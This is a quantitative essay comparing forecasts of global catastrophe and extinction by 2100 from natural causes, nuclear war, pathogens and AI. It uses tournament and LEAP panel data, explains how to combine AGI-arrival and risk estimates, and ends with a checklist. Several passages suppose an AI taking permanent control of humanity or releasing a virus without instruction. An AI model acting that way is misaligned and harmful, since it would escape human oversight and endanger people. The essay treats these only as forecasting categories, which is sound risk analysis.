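The historical record is most informative about the risk of natural extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years. If asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases together had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this reasoning in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% a century.

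One difficulty is that people can only observe a history in which their own species survived. The three researchers therefore compared their limits with how long other mammals and early human species lasted, and found the two consistent. But the limits apply only to dangers that existed throughout those 200,000 years, which excludes nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI.

Since 1900, two fast-moving natural pandemics, the influenza of 1918 and Covid-19, have each killed more than one person in a thousand. That is about one every 60 years. Even by high estimates, the 1918 influenza killed around 5% of humanity, half the threshold for a global catastrophe.

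To get from there to 10%, a forecaster has to assume how quickly pandemics become rarer as they become deadlier. If pandemics ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, the chance of one that kills 10% of humanity between 2027 and 2100 is about 1.2%. If they are a fifth as common, the chance is about 4.6%. There have been too few severe pandemics to show which assumption is better, and conditions have changed since 1918, with better medicine but far more travel.

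The record for nuclear war is shorter. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and if that is still true at the end of 2026, the run will have lasted 81 years. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 4%, the probability of such a long run would have been under 4%, so the true chance was probably lower. But the probability would have been 44% with a yearly chance of 1%, and 92% with a yearly chance of 0.1%, so the record doesn't show which of those is closer to the truth. A 1% yearly chance would mean a 52% chance of at least one nuclear war between 2027 and 2100, while a 0.1% yearly chance would mean 7%.

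Most nuclear wars might fall short of a global catastrophe, since a government could use a few weapons and then stop. If the chance of nuclear war by 2100 is 20%, and one in five such wars would kill more than 10% of humanity, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by then is 4%.

Engineered pathogens have no comparable record. For nearly all of history nobody could design a virus, so the absence of attacks then is no evidence about the future. Few years have passed since, and conditions change each year as equipment gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. Natural pandemics are a poor substitute because evolution doesn't favour diseases that kill as many people as possible, while an attacker might. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, as they do with AGI.

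### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people estimated all of these dangers. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, about half the participants were superforecasters and half were experts. From June to October 2022, they made forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams. The institute offered prizes for good written explanations of their forecasts.

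Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so on long-range questions participants also predicted how the other superforecasters and experts would answer. Those who predicted these answers most accurately got the highest scores. The institute's funders worried that discussing diseases could spread dangerous information, so participants answered the questions about pathogens in a separate survey afterwards.

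The table sets the superforecasters' medians beside the estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord published in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

| Cause | Global catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
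| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural disasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.67% |

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors in many countries, whereas an AI trying to get rid of people might keep searching for survivors.

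The tournament's AI experts were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. They gave it a 12% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. For all causes together, the median expert gave 20% and 6%. AI accounts for about 60% of the experts' total for catastrophe, compared with 24% of the superforecasters'. The experts' share is approximate because only AI specialists supplied the 12% figure, while experts in every field supplied the 20%.

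The superforecasters' median extinction estimates for the separate causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes, because the institute asked for the total in a separate question and medians needn't add up. AI accounts for 38% of the total they stated but 81% of the sum of the separate estimates.

Some of the gap between the two groups isn't specific to AI. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. Someone who is more pessimistic about every danger can have a higher total without attributing a larger share of it to AI. But the two groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war, so general pessimism can't explain the whole gap.

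Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates. The median estimate for an AI catastrophe was 12% among all the AI experts but 3% among those in the top fifth. This is only a slight reason to lower the experts' figure, because the top fifth had only five people. The scores also depended on knowing what other participants thought. The superforecasters outscored the experts mainly by predicting each other's answers, perhaps because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

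### Where estimates agree

Ord's total, about one in six, is far higher than the superforecasters' 1%. He counts all existential catastrophes, not only extinction, and his period is 20 years longer.

Comparing the estimates for each cause is more informative than comparing the totals. Ord and the superforecasters give similar estimates for nuclear weapons, at 0.1% and 0.074%. Their estimates differ by a factor of two to six for natural pathogens and other natural disasters, 26 for AI, and 330 for engineered pathogens. Ord's broader definition might explain much of the gap for AI, since an AI could take permanent control without killing everyone, but it seems less likely to explain the gap for engineered pathogens.

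The two sets of estimates are closest for dangers with a long record. Likewise, *The Extinction Tournament* finds that the tournament's superforecasters and experts gave similar answers on topics with clear past data, such as global warming, but diverged on events that had never happened.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that these probabilities do not come from any validated model or method, and this gives that view some support. Putting the estimates in a table makes the problem worse, because the 0.0043% for natural disasters and the 0.38% for AI look equally reliable, though only the first is backed by 200,000 years of evidence. The essay does not object to forecasting in general, and one of its two writers, Arvind Narayanan, advises the LEAP panel and considers it extremely valuable.

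The objection is a good reason not to trust the second digit of any of these figures. It doesn't show that the risk from AI is small, and it applies almost as much to engineered pathogens. A government dividing money among vaccines, arms control and AI safety will compare the dangers somehow, and a rough estimate given with the range of disagreement is better than a comparison nobody has written down.

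### The LEAP panel's estimates

The most useful recent evidence comes from the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for overall probabilities, and also for probabilities if AI progress is slow or rapid until 2030. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it at least matches the best people at mental and physical tasks.

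The institute also gives the experts' overall estimates in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. The superforecasters' figures come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek article on Bloomberg's reporting about the survey.

| Median chance that AI causes a global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
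|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, with no assumption about progress | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Four AI models, with no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Both experts and superforecasters roughly doubled their estimates when told to assume rapid progress, according to Insider.gr. For the superforecasters, that implies about 5% by 2100, half the experts' figure. Forecasters on both sides of the debate said the main reason was that fast progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one killed 10% of humanity.

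The superforecasters' 2.4% is almost the same as the 2.13% from the tournament four years earlier, although AI had advanced much faster than most of them expected. The experts' figures, 12% in the tournament and 5% in LEAP, come from different panels, so the apparent drop is not good evidence that experts have become less worried. The tournament's 30 AI experts had volunteered for months of debate about existential risk, while LEAP's panel is broader.

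The LEAP experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10% with no assumption about AI, and at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The institute also divided each person's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the risk from all causes. The median share was about 67% in the rapid case and 30% in the slow one. Dividing the median AI risk in the slow case, 2%, by the 30% share gives a total risk of about 7%. This is only a rough estimate, because the person with the median share may not be the person with the median risk.

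Subtracting AI's part from these totals leaves about 5 percentage points whether experts assume slow AI progress, rapid progress, or neither. This rough calculation suggests that they expect faster AI progress to add a new danger and leave the others about as large.

The last row of the table covers four AI models, the most capable eligible one from each family, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On 10 September 2026, their median was 12.3% for a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 19% for one from any cause, so AI's share was about 65%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in July an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. That benchmark can't test forecasts for 2100. The models also learned from text that includes people's arguments about AI risk, so their answers aren't an independent opinion.

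The models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), published less than two weeks after the launch, reports a figure of less than 5% for 2050, although the institute had given 6%. The dashboard may be more useful for the smaller disasters it also tracks because, as Harford points out, people can observe those, and they may provide evidence about larger ones.

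### When AI is only one of the causes

Dividing the total risk between AI and everything else assumes that each catastrophe has one cause. Many would have several, and whether those count as AI catastrophes depends on the rule used to classify them.

| Event | AI is the immediate cause | It would not have happened without AI | AI played some part |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system releases a virus without anyone's instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
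| A person releases a virus they could design only with AI's help | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| A person uses AI to save time on a virus they would have made anyway | No | No | Yes |
| A false alarm from an AI system leads to a nuclear war that nothing else would have started | Arguable | Yes | Yes |

The definition of an AGI-driven catastrophe uses the rule in the third column, with AGI in place of AI. The question on the institute's dashboard is about catastrophes in which AI was the "proximate cause", which is closer to the second column. The institute's account of the LEAP survey uses both "AI-related" and "directly caused by AI". Forecasters who expect the same events could give different numbers because they read these phrases differently.

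The panel's written reasons suggest that this happened. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others treated war and disease as substantial dangers in their own right. One participant, quoted by Insider.gr, thought deaths on this scale would probably involve human decisions even if AI had a supporting role. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had also recognised AI as a possible "force multiplier" for other risks.

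If AI is part of almost everything by 2080, it will play some part in almost any disaster, just as electricity does now. Its share of the risk could then rise to nearly 100% without the world becoming more dangerous. Such relabelling can't fully explain the LEAP results, because the total risk also rises, from about 7% in the slow case to 15% in the rapid one. Experts therefore expect rapid progress to cause catastrophes that would not otherwise happen.

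An estimate of how much AI adds to a specific danger avoids some of these problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, and 1.5% if language models had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

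On those figures, AI accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points. If such an epidemic happened in a world with those AI abilities, there would be an 80% chance that it would not have happened without them. This assumes that AI caused the whole increase. A world where AI is that good at virology might also have cheaper laboratory equipment and more trained biologists, which would raise the risk by themselves. A global catastrophe would also kill about 8,000 times as many people as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, and AI's share of the risk could be larger or smaller for epidemics of that size.

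Even with a clear rule, the shares of different causes can add up to more than 100%. Suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points that the experts give AI in the rapid case come from nuclear wars that start because of AI. Those 4 points also count toward the total for nuclear weapons, since either better control of AI or disarmament would prevent those wars. So even if AI's share is 67%, governments could prevent more than the remaining 33% by working on other dangers.

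Some lists avoid the overlap by putting each combined danger under one heading. 24 Chasa's *17 заплахи пред оцеляването на хората и Земята до 2100 г*, a Bulgarian news report from October 2026, covers the findings of a 35-expert commission, published in *The Lancet*. The commission named nuclear war and malicious use of AI as the two threats that could cause the most destruction in a short time, and it counted biological weapons made with AI as malicious use of AI. Many of its 17 threats, such as air pollution and antibiotic resistance, could kill enormous numbers of people, but too gradually to count as a global catastrophe.

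### Whether AGI could make other catastrophes less likely

AGI could also prevent disasters. It might help scientists detect a new disease within days and design a vaccine soon afterwards, or help governments verify that rivals are keeping to an arms treaty. A full account of the danger would subtract the catastrophes that AGI prevents from those it causes.

This benefit can be no larger than the risk from other causes. By the LEAP experts' estimates, there is about a 5% chance that something other than AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100. Even if AGI removed all of that risk at once, it would offset only half of the 10 percentage points of risk that the experts attribute to AI under rapid progress. In practice AGI would remove less, because it couldn't prevent catastrophes that happened before it arrived, and some defences would take years to build.

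Superforecasters have more reason to expect AGI's benefit to outweigh its danger. In 2022 they put the total risk of catastrophe from all causes about 7 percentage points above the risk from AI. If they put the risk from AI under rapid progress at about 5%, AGI would need to prevent roughly 70% of the other catastrophes to break even, which is still demanding. AI could also make some of these dangers worse, for example by helping attackers more than it helps vaccine designers.

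The comparison changes over longer periods. A 5% risk from other dangers between 2027 and 2100 amounts to about 0.07% a year. If AGI carried a single 10% risk when it arrived and then removed the other dangers permanently, it would take about 150 years to prevent as much risk as it brought. That might persuade someone who cares equally about people in distant centuries. But the calculation treats all catastrophes as equally bad, and if AGI causes extinction, later centuries can't make up the loss. It also assumes that the choice is between AGI now and no AGI ever, when a safer AGI built later might bring most of the same benefits.

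### How much of the danger depends on AGI

The figures for AI include harm from systems weaker than AGI. The LEAP experts' 2% in the slow scenario is a rough upper limit on the risk from those weaker systems. If weaker AI is no more dangerous in the other scenarios, at least 8 of the 10 percentage points in the rapid scenario depend on much more capable systems. The rapid scenario includes physical work, so it is closer to HLMI than to the panel's definition of AGI.

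With no assumption about how fast AI progresses, the experts attribute 5 of the 10 points of total risk to AI. Up to 2 of those 5 might come from systems weaker than AGI, so AGI accounts for about 30% to 50% of the risk of a global catastrophe this century. If progress is rapid, the same reasoning puts AGI's share at 53% to 67%. Someone who expects AGI soon can therefore reasonably claim that it is the main source of danger. But on the experts' overall estimates, at least half of the risk comes from causes other than AGI, and superforecasters attribute an even larger share to other causes.

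AGI probably accounts for a larger share of the danger of extinction than of the danger of mass death. AI is the largest single cause of extinction in the superforecasters' estimates, and of existential catastrophe in Ord's. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume AGI by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the economy as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Part of the rise may be because the earlier question asked only about extinction caused by AI, while the later one asked about extinction from any cause.

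The LEAP questions about mass death leave out futures in which AI takes permanent control but few people die. Nuclear weapons and diseases are much less likely to produce that outcome, so counting it would raise AI's share of existential risk above its share of global catastrophes.

A smaller share of the total danger doesn't necessarily make AI a lower priority for spending. When tournament participants chose how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both groups gave the most to AI, even though the superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. In a survey after the tournament, participants also divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody had spent anything yet, and the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they may have thought work on AI was underfunded compared with work on nuclear risk.

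## Combining the estimates

Subtracting the chance of an AGI-driven catastrophe from the chance of AGI is easy if both estimates refer to the same technology, outcome and period. Few people have published two estimates that match in this way, so most of these calculations need extra assumptions.

### Six calculations

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070, and his premises multiply to about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by then. Both estimates are his and have the same end year, so subtracting the second from the first is sound and leaves about 60%. He would add one or two percentage points to the risk for catastrophes that don't fit his premises, which would lower the result to 58% or 59%. In 2022 he raised his risk estimate above 10%. If he still held the 65% then, the result is below 55%. He stresses that his figures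 are for 2070 and would be higher for later dates.

However, the 60% is for APS systems, and AGI may be much harder to build. In 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 but AGI only a 40% chance. If Carlsmith also thought AGI was half as likely as APS systems, he would give AGI about a 33% chance by 2070, and his chance of AGI without a catastrophe could be no higher than that.

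The same superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying this by the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives a 2.4% chance of both, which leaves 37.6% for AGI by 2070 with no such catastrophe by 2200. These two estimates match better than any other pair here because the 40% is the probability of the 6% estimate's condition. The 6% excludes catastrophes that people might cause with an AGI that obeys them.

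LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask them how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives, so a rough substitute is the 10% chance they gave that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid until 2030. Multiplying 80% by the remaining 90% gives a 72% chance of AGI without a catastrophe that it causes. But weaker AI could cause some of those catastrophes, and the 2% risk they gave for the slow scenario is a rough estimate of that risk. Subtracting it lowers the risk from AGI to 8% and raises the result to about 74%. That may be slightly too high, because AGI that arrives after 2030 could account for part of the 2%.

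A bigger problem with the stand-in is that it describes a world in which AI matches the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, while the panel's median year for AGI is 2050. The experts' overall estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's account is a better match. It puts the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, with no assumption about progress. This figure already allows for futures without AGI, so it can be subtracted directly from the 80% chance of AGI, which leaves 75%. If AI weaker than AGI accounts for 2 of the 5 points, only 3 are subtracted and the result is 77%.

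Even these two estimates don't fit together perfectly. The institute counts an AI system as AGI only if it is on sale. If a company kept its AGI private and the system caused a catastrophe, the 5% would include the catastrophe, but the 80% might not include the AGI. The 5% also leaves out futures in which AI takes permanent control but few people die.

The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. They didn't give a probability of AGI by 2100, but none of them put the date for a 50% chance of AGI later than 2045, so 95% is a reasonable assumption. If AGI causes all of the risk, the chance of AGI without a catastrophe that it causes is 70%. If other causes account for 5 of the 25 points, the chance is 75%. The respondents disagreed widely, however. The middle half gave risks from 14% to 50%, which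 would put the chance between 81% and 45% if AGI causes all of the risk.

In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked the same people for the chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work, and of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The sceptics gave 90% and 0.12%, and the concerned group gave 88% and 20%. Subtracting the second estimate from the first puts the chance of such AI without the catastrophe at just under 90% for the sceptics and 68% for the concerned group.

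The project's definition of existential catastrophe was unusually narrow. It covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the world's yearly output below $1 trillion, or its population below a million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count. The safety leaders' definition includes permanent disempowerment, so the concerned group's 68% would probably be lower under that definition.

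| Forecasters | AGI or nearest milestone | Catastrophe it causes | Milestone without that catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, to 2070 | 65% | 5% | 60% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters, AGI by 2070 and harm by 2200 | 40% | 2.4% | 38% |
| Sceptics, to 2100 | 90% | 0.12% | 90% |
| Concerned experts, to 2100 | 88% | 20% | 68% |
| LEAP experts, to 2100 | 80% | 3% to 5% | 75% to 77% |
| Safety leaders, to 2100 | 95% (assumed) | Up to 25% | 70% or more |

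The last column is a poor guide to how worried a group is. Good Judgment's superforecasters have the lowest figure because they doubted that AGI would arrive by 2070, not because they thought it very dangerous. The LEAP experts' and safety leaders' figures are only a few points apart, although the safety leaders put the chance of a catastrophe at least five times as high, using a broader definition.

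### When the risk depends on the arrival date

All six calculations use one risk figure regardless of when AGI arrives. In 2022 a participant in an online exchange about AI risk published a separate figure for each of five periods. They thought later arrival would be somewhat safer, mainly because researchers would have more time for technical work and more people could join the field. They were less sure that extra time would help governments and companies coordinate, since the leading companies by then might care less about safety.

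The overall risk is the sum of each period's chance of AGI multiplied by that period's risk. The table shows this calculation for the participant's own arrival chances and for an invented set in which AGI is much more likely before 2040. Earlier dates are worth testing because Todd found that almost everyone had recently underestimated AI progress.

| AGI arrives | Risk if it does | Participant's chance of arrival | Adds to the total | Earlier chance of arrival | Adds to the total |
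|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65 | 0% | 0 |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8 | 40% | 24 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4 | 35% | 19.25 |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5 | 15% | 7.5 |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1 | 10% | 4.5 |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 55.25% |

Raising the chance of AGI before 2040 from 37% to 75% increases the total risk by only about 5 percentage points. Even if AGI were certain to arrive between 2025 and 2030, the total risk would be 60%. This participant thought AGI very dangerous whenever it came, so its date has little effect on the total.

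The date matters much more if the forecast has a deadline. On the participant's own figures, there is about a 21% chance that AGI arrives before 2040 and later causes a catastrophe, and a 16% chance that it arrives before 2040 and never causes one. With the earlier dates, these rise to 43% and 32%. The chance of AGI without catastrophe doubles even though AGI has become slightly more dangerous on average, so a rise in that chance doesn't always mean that AGI is safer.

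LEAP's experts seem to link risk to speed more strongly, since their 10% for rapid progress is five times their 2% for slow progress. Part of that gap may reflect a lower chance of AGI under slow progress, because the figures aren't conditional on AGI being built. For example, if AGI were certain by 2100 after rapid progress but had a 50% chance after slow progress, and carried the same 10% risk in both cases, the slow figure would be 5%. The lower chance of AGI would then account for a factor of two.

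In September 2026, the AI models on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard each forecast the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months later. They also estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, with and without assuming a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecast. The assumption typically raised a model's estimate by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

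The experts' own overall risk estimate of 5% is preferable to one calculated from LEAP's scenarios. *Introducing LEAP* gave a figure of 23% for rapid progress, and weighting the 10% risk by 23% and the 2% risk by 77% produces 3.8%. But the 23% is an expected share of panellists, not a probability, and the calculation leaves out the moderate scenario.

### Four possible outcomes

AGI may or may not arrive, with or without a catastrophe, which makes four possible outcomes. The LEAP experts' figures for global catastrophe are enough to roughly estimate the probability of each.

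For 2100, AGI accounts for 3 to 5 percentage points of the risk, and the table uses 4. The experts put the risk from all causes at 10%, which leaves 6 points for everything else, including weaker AI. If those other catastrophes were equally likely with and without AGI, 1.2 of the 6 points would fall in the 20% of futures without AGI. But some of them would prevent AGI by stopping AI research, so the table uses 2 points for futures without AGI.

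The same method works for 2050. The experts put the chance of AGI by then at about 40%. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 4.2% from all causes and 2% from AI, though up to 1 percentage point of the AI risk might come from systems weaker than AGI.

| Outcome | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, and no AGI-driven catastrophe | 38.5% | 76% |
| AGI, and an AGI-driven catastrophe | 1.5% | 4% |
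| No AGI, and no other catastrophe | 58% | 18% |
| No AGI, and another catastrophe | 2% | 2% |

The first row includes futures in which AGI arrives and something else, such as a nuclear war, kills more than 10% of humanity. By 2100 these make up 4 of the 76 percentage points, so the chance of AGI with no global catastrophe of any kind is about 72%.

The 2100 column combines an 80% chance of AGI, a 5% risk that AGI, if it arrives, causes a catastrophe, and a 10% chance of another catastrophe if AGI never arrives. The next table changes one of these inputs at a time. The ranges are judgements, chosen to cover much of the disagreement between forecasters, although the sceptics' risk estimate is below the range used here.

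| Outcome by 2100 | Chance of AGI rises from 60% to 95% | Risk given AGI rises from 1% to 25% | Chance of another catastrophe without AGI rises from 5% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, and no AGI-driven catastrophe | 57% to 90% | 79% to 60% | No change |
| AGI, and an AGI-driven catastrophe | 3% to 4.8% | 0.8% to 20% | No change |
| No AGI, and no other catastrophe | 36% to 4.5% | No change | 19% to 14% |
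| No AGI, and another catastrophe | 4% to 0.5% | No change | 1% to 6% |

The chance of AGI has the largest effect on the first and third outcomes. The risk given AGI has by far the largest effect on the second. The danger from other causes affects the last outcome slightly more than the chance of AGI does.

The chance of an AGI-driven catastrophe this century therefore depends little on whether AGI has an 80% or a 95% chance of arriving. Evidence about whether developers can control AGI would be more informative. For 2050, the arrival date matters more, because estimates of the chance of AGI by then range from the 6% base rate to over 90%. If the risk of catastrophe given AGI is 5%, the chance of an AGI-driven catastrophe ranges from 0.3% to more than 4.5%.

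### Common errors

Multiplying medians from different groups can produce a number that nobody believes. Suppose one group gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, and another group gives 30% and 5%. Their estimates of an AGI-driven catastrophe are 36% and 1.5%. Multiplying the first group's chance of AGI by the second group's risk gives 4.5%, an eighth of the first group's estimate and three times the second's.

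Multiplying medians can mislead even within a group. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI at 90%, 60% and 30%, and the risk of catastrophe if it arrives at 40%, 5% and 20%, respectively. The medians are 60% and 20%, which multiply to 12%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives 36%, 3% and 6%, with a median of 6%. Whoever runs the survey should multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

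A second error is to treat an overall risk estimate as if it assumed that AGI will exist. The LEAP experts' 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 already reflects their doubts about whether AGI will exist by then. Multiplying it by their 40% chance of AGI counts those doubts twice and gives 0.8%, less than half the right figure. The error is smaller when AGI is nearly certain. Multiplying the safety leaders' 25% risk by an assumed 95% chance of AGI gives 24%.

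Combining estimates with different time limits can cause a larger error. The safety leaders' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, but their 25% risk of catastrophe runs to 2100, and much of it comes from later years and from AGI built after 2033. Subtracting the 25% from the 50% would give a 25% chance of AGI by 2033 without catastrophe, as if half of all AGIs built by then would end in disaster.

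People also confuse mass death with extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' estimate for mass death was 12%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) gives their estimate for extinction as 3%, so quoting the 12% as a risk of extinction would overstate their view fourfold. Making the same mistake with the superforecasters' 2.13% for mass death would overstate their estimate more than fivefold.

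Thresholds for catastrophe can be too low as well as too high. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a news report on the Delphi study, describes "a very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years, although $100 billion in losses was enough to count as one. The LEAP experts' median probability for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 was 0.3%.

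The last common error is to ignore catastrophes and pauses that would prevent AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2050 if nothing stops the research, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. The chance of AGI without a catastrophe that it causes seems to be 54%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that a long pause prevents AGI by 2050, and a further 5% chance that a war or pandemic does instead. The chance of AGI then falls to 45%, and the chance of AGI without a catastrophe that it causes falls to 40.5%.

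Some government restrictions wouldn't pause AI development, though. A company could keep improving a system it wasn't allowed to sell, so it would be wrong to halve every AGI forecast because the median LEAP expert sees a 50% chance of a restricted release by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. This didn't count towards the panel's question because both models had already been released. Limiting who may use a model also doesn't ban a company from building the next one.

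### A checklist for published estimates

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, found that many experts made predictions too vague for anyone to score. As Harford explains, Tetlock's solution was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Waiting doesn't work for a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score a correct one. Readers can still check whether an estimate is clear enough to use:

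- What must a system be able to do to count as AGI, and does the risk estimate use the same definition?
- Does "catastrophe" mean a number of deaths, a sum of money, extinction, or a permanent loss of control?
- By what year must each event happen?
- Does the risk estimate assume that AGI arrives, or does it include futures without AGI?
- Does it cover only catastrophes that AGI causes, or also those from weaker AI and other technologies?
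- Does the forecast assume that no war, pause or new law will slow the research?
- Did the same people give both numbers, and when?
- Is the number the probability of the event, or a guess about how other people will answer?

It also helps to ask why someone published an estimate. Harford points out that people make predictions to start conversations, attract attention and build reputations, as well as to inform. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the forecasts that came true. An estimate published for attention could still be right, but readers should look for the forecaster's other predictions, including the ones that failed.

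Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, put the chance that AI will kill all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade". The outcome and deadline are clear, and the probability isn't conditional on AGI arriving. But he doesn't give a chance of AGI in this statement, so it isn't enough to work out how likely AGI is without a catastrophe. If he thinks that AGI has a 95% chance of arriving within the decade, and that only AGI could kill everyone, the chance of AGI without extinction is less than 85%. If he instead gives AGI a 50% chance, that figure falls to less than 40%, and the risk of extinction given AGI is above 20%.
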